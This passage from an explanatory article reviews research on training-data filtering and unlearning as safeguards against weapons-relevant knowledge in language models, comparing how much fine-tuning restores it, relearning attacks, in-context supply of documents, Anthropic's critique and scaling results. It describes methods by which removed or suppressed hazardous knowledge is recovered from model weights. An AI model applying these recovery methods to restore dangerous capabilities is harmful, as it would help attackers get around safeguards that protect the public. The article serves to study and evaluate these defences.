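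| Filter | Model size | Text needed to undo it, compared with RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, strict document filter | 254 million | 7 times as much |
| Rathi and Radford, document filter | 1.8 billion | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford, loss masking | 1.8 billion | 3 times |
| Rathi and Radford, token removal | 1.8 billion | 13 times |

A filter counts as undone here when the model predicts text on the subject as well as an unfiltered model does. By that measure, Rathi and Radford's document filter was barely more durable than unlearning.

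Studies also seem to disagree about whether larger models are harder to restore. Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost of recovery rises with model size, while Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training. Both can be true. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models needed about 130,000 tokens of medical papers at 113 million parameters and 100,000 at 1.03 billion. The computing cost of a token is roughly proportional to model size, so restoring the larger model cost

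(100,000 × 1,030) / (130,000 × 113) ≈ 7 times as much

But training it had taken about 83 times as much, so the attack had shrunk about twelvefold as a share of the original training. Even with the extra suppression that Glarou and Jaggi added to filtering, restoring the larger model took only 0.01% as many tokens as its pretraining.

### Bringing back what unlearning hid

In all these attacks, the fine-tuning text covered the missing subject, so a filtered model could learn from it. An unlearned model can recover knowledge after fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain it.

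In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this with zephyr-7b, an open chat model, after unlearning had suppressed its answers to WMDP questions. They found public articles related to 15 of the questions and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general knowledge from them, leaving out the answers to the test questions. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on these paragraphs and asked it 70 questions without multiple-choice options. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the average grade was 5.92 before unlearning, 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after fine-tuning.

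If the paragraphs didn't contain the answers, they must already have been in the model's weights. But some of the gain may only reflect better prose, since the unlearned model often wrote near-gibberish and training on ordinary paragraphs could have raised its grades.

A smaller experiment by Hu and colleagues avoids this problem. They had a model memorize lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony". The model began to write "Mark" again, although the new text never contained that name. When the original lists had repeated the pair seven times, the model recovered it in every test. With three repetitions it did so 23% of the time, and with one it never did. Lucky guesses would not depend on the number of repetitions. Fine-tuning on unrelated gibberish worked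 much less well, bringing the pair back only 9% of the time.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this reasoning into a general test. They start with facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and ask about the rest. Knowing when 600 other things happened doesn't tell anyone whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, so a model that gives the right year more often after retraining must have stored it. In their definition, unlearning has removed a fact only if

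I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I measures how much information those weights contain about the answer. If the organization had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should be the same.

Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining for every unlearning method tested that left the model's other abilities largely intact. This figure is slightly inflated because it includes correct guesses. On four-option questions, a model with 70% accuracy originally and 61.6% after retraining would have recovered 88% of its accuracy but only 81% of its advantage over chance.

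Two later papers support the view that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) traces the recovery to shared syntax, which can't teach a model facts by itself. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined small networks that compute logical formulas. Fine-tuning on unrelated parts of a formula brought back an erased part, and the weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during the erasure.

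A filtered model should fail Deeb and Roger's test because it has no stored facts to recover. But the test can detect stored facts only if they can't be inferred from the fine-tuning data. If a model names *Winter Ferries* after fine-tuning on the titles of other composers' symphonies, it must already have had the title of Hedda Brunvoll's symphony in its weights. If it names the title after fine-tuning on the two pages about the Bergen concert, it may have inferred it. In a subject such as chemistry, where facts can be derived from one another, a filtered model that improves after training on related facts may also be inferring the answers.

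### Supplying the knowledge in context

Users can also give the model documents to read without changing its weights. A person or a search tool has to find the right documents, and the model has to know enough of the surrounding science to use them. The evidence that this works is strong, since the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested did well when given the relevant abstract. Combining many papers that each contain part of a procedure would be harder, and closer to doing research.

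Roland and colleagues argue that a filter is still worth having, because a user who must first supply a model with a lot of virology text pays for the extra computing and gives the developer a chance to notice. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a long chain of thought on a forbidden subject gives monitoring software more to detect. Neither kind of monitoring works on an open-weight model that users run on their own computers.

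### Anthropic's objection to filtering

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had judged filtering a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged that a model without the knowledge can't help an attacker who bypasses its safeguards or steals its weights. But removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively little effect on models' abilities in those fields. Removing more had mixed results, and Wei thought an effective filter would probably have to delete so much biology and chemistry that models would become much less useful to scientists.

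Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic had also tried filtering that material, but this did not give the company enough assurance. It preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which can be updated when someone finds a new way to get past them.

A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team, speaking personally, replied that the statement left out most of what readers needed to judge it. Wei had not said how far dangerous abilities fell compared with knowledge of ordinary biology, or whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages. The statement also left unclear whether Anthropic had tested its models with exam questions or practical tasks, and whether it had run the experiments itself or extrapolated from simpler ones. These details matter because replacing deleted documents with extra general biology had prevented most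 of the damage to harmless knowledge in the *Deep Ignorance* project. Cost would not have prevented such tests, since another participant estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000.

The experiment Chen and colleagues had published at Anthropic sounded more encouraging, but its 33% reduction was only a small fall in accuracy, which is compatible with what Wei wrote. Wei and the *Deep Ignorance* team were also considering different products. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model with search tools, running on its own servers behind other safeguards, would be unhelpful to a weapon maker. *Deep Ignorance* examined what an attacker could get out of a small model after downloading it. A filter that fails the first test can still be useful in the second case, where the developer has few other defences. This point, made in the reply about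 open-weight models, is the strongest part of the case for filtering.

It also suggested that, to avoid hindering scientists, a developer could train one model on filtered text and then split it into two versions. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version, and registered biologists would get a version trained further on the removed text. Rathi and Radford propose something similar and think that adding the text back would be reasonably efficient for a developer. If so, restoring the knowledge would probably also be efficient for an attacker who has the weights and the same text.

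Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the modular method by Roland and colleagues as an alternative that needs only one training run. With four modules, that run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. But the method doesn't solve the main problem Wei raises, because some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

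### People worked it out once

Another participant in the discussion argued that filtering cannot last, even if a model has no tools, because people once worked out the dangerous knowledge without being told it, and a sufficiently capable model could do the same from first principles.

The first premise is true only if deriving something includes doing experiments. The people who made these discoveries took measurements, failed and tried again, often over years. Failed experiments showed them that they were wrong, and a model reasoning by itself doesn't have that check.

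A harmless example shows how much it matters whether guesses can be checked. Suppose a filter has removed every recipe for a certain pottery glaze. The recipe depends on six choices, such as the minerals and the firing temperature, and each has five plausible options, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible recipes. A potter who learns only whether the finished pot came out right will need about 7,800 firings on average, while one who can test each choice separately will need about 18 trials. If the chemistry left in the training text narrows each choice to two options, 64 recipes remain. A model trained on that text but unable to test its answers will still name the right recipe only about once in 64 attempts, with no way to tell which attempt was correct.

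The second premise is that a capable model could do what those people did. In some ways its task would be easier, because it starts with scientific knowledge the discoverers lacked and the user's question reveals that a solution exists. A user with a laboratory could run the experiments and report the results, so the model would only have to suggest what to try next. This is the most plausible version of the argument, but it applies only to users who can already do much of the work.

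To infer a filtered fact, the model also has to find the facts that imply it, and a filter may leave many of those in place. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that fully removing a single family relationship could require removing more than ten facts, because a model can infer some relationships from others, such as someone's grandfather from two facts about fathers. None of the four unlearning methods it tested could do this thoroughly while preserving enough of the models' other knowledge. A subject filter removes many related facts at once, so it should block more of these inferences, but facts just outside the subject remain.

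The conjecture about reading and writing features weighs against the rederivation argument, because it implies that inventing things by reasoning is disproportionately hard. The record so far fits neither view neatly, since models have found new mathematical results but failed to reinvent some known algorithms. The rederivation argument is probably right that a filter can't put derivable knowledge permanently out of reach, but it doesn't establish how capable a model would have to be or how many experiments it would need.

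### Does filtering weaken as models improve?

One participant thought that Anthropic's results might have been disappointing because stronger models inferred the missing parts. Another answered that there seemed to be no evidence for this, and scaling studies have since provided evidence against it. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for their stricter filtering up to 3 billion. Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on virology as size increased.

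These results describe what models learn from their training data. A larger unfiltered model learns more about virology, so the gap between it and a filtered model can widen even if the filtered model gets no worse. None of the studies gave a filtered model a search tool or trained it to reason at length, the two conditions under which greater ability would most plausibly help close the gap. Rathi and Radford call for studies of models with more than 7 billion parameters.

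### How developers use filtering now

Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, and AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited it to justify releasing weights. Outsiders seldom learn what a filter removed. According to OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that no provider they knew of had described its filtering methods.

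According to a participant in the early-2026 discussion, Anthropic filtered some weapons-related text from the training data of Claude Opus 4 but could not show that the model stayed below the company's risk threshold.

Some filters have little to do with weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models.

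In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei named modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. He also called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are public.
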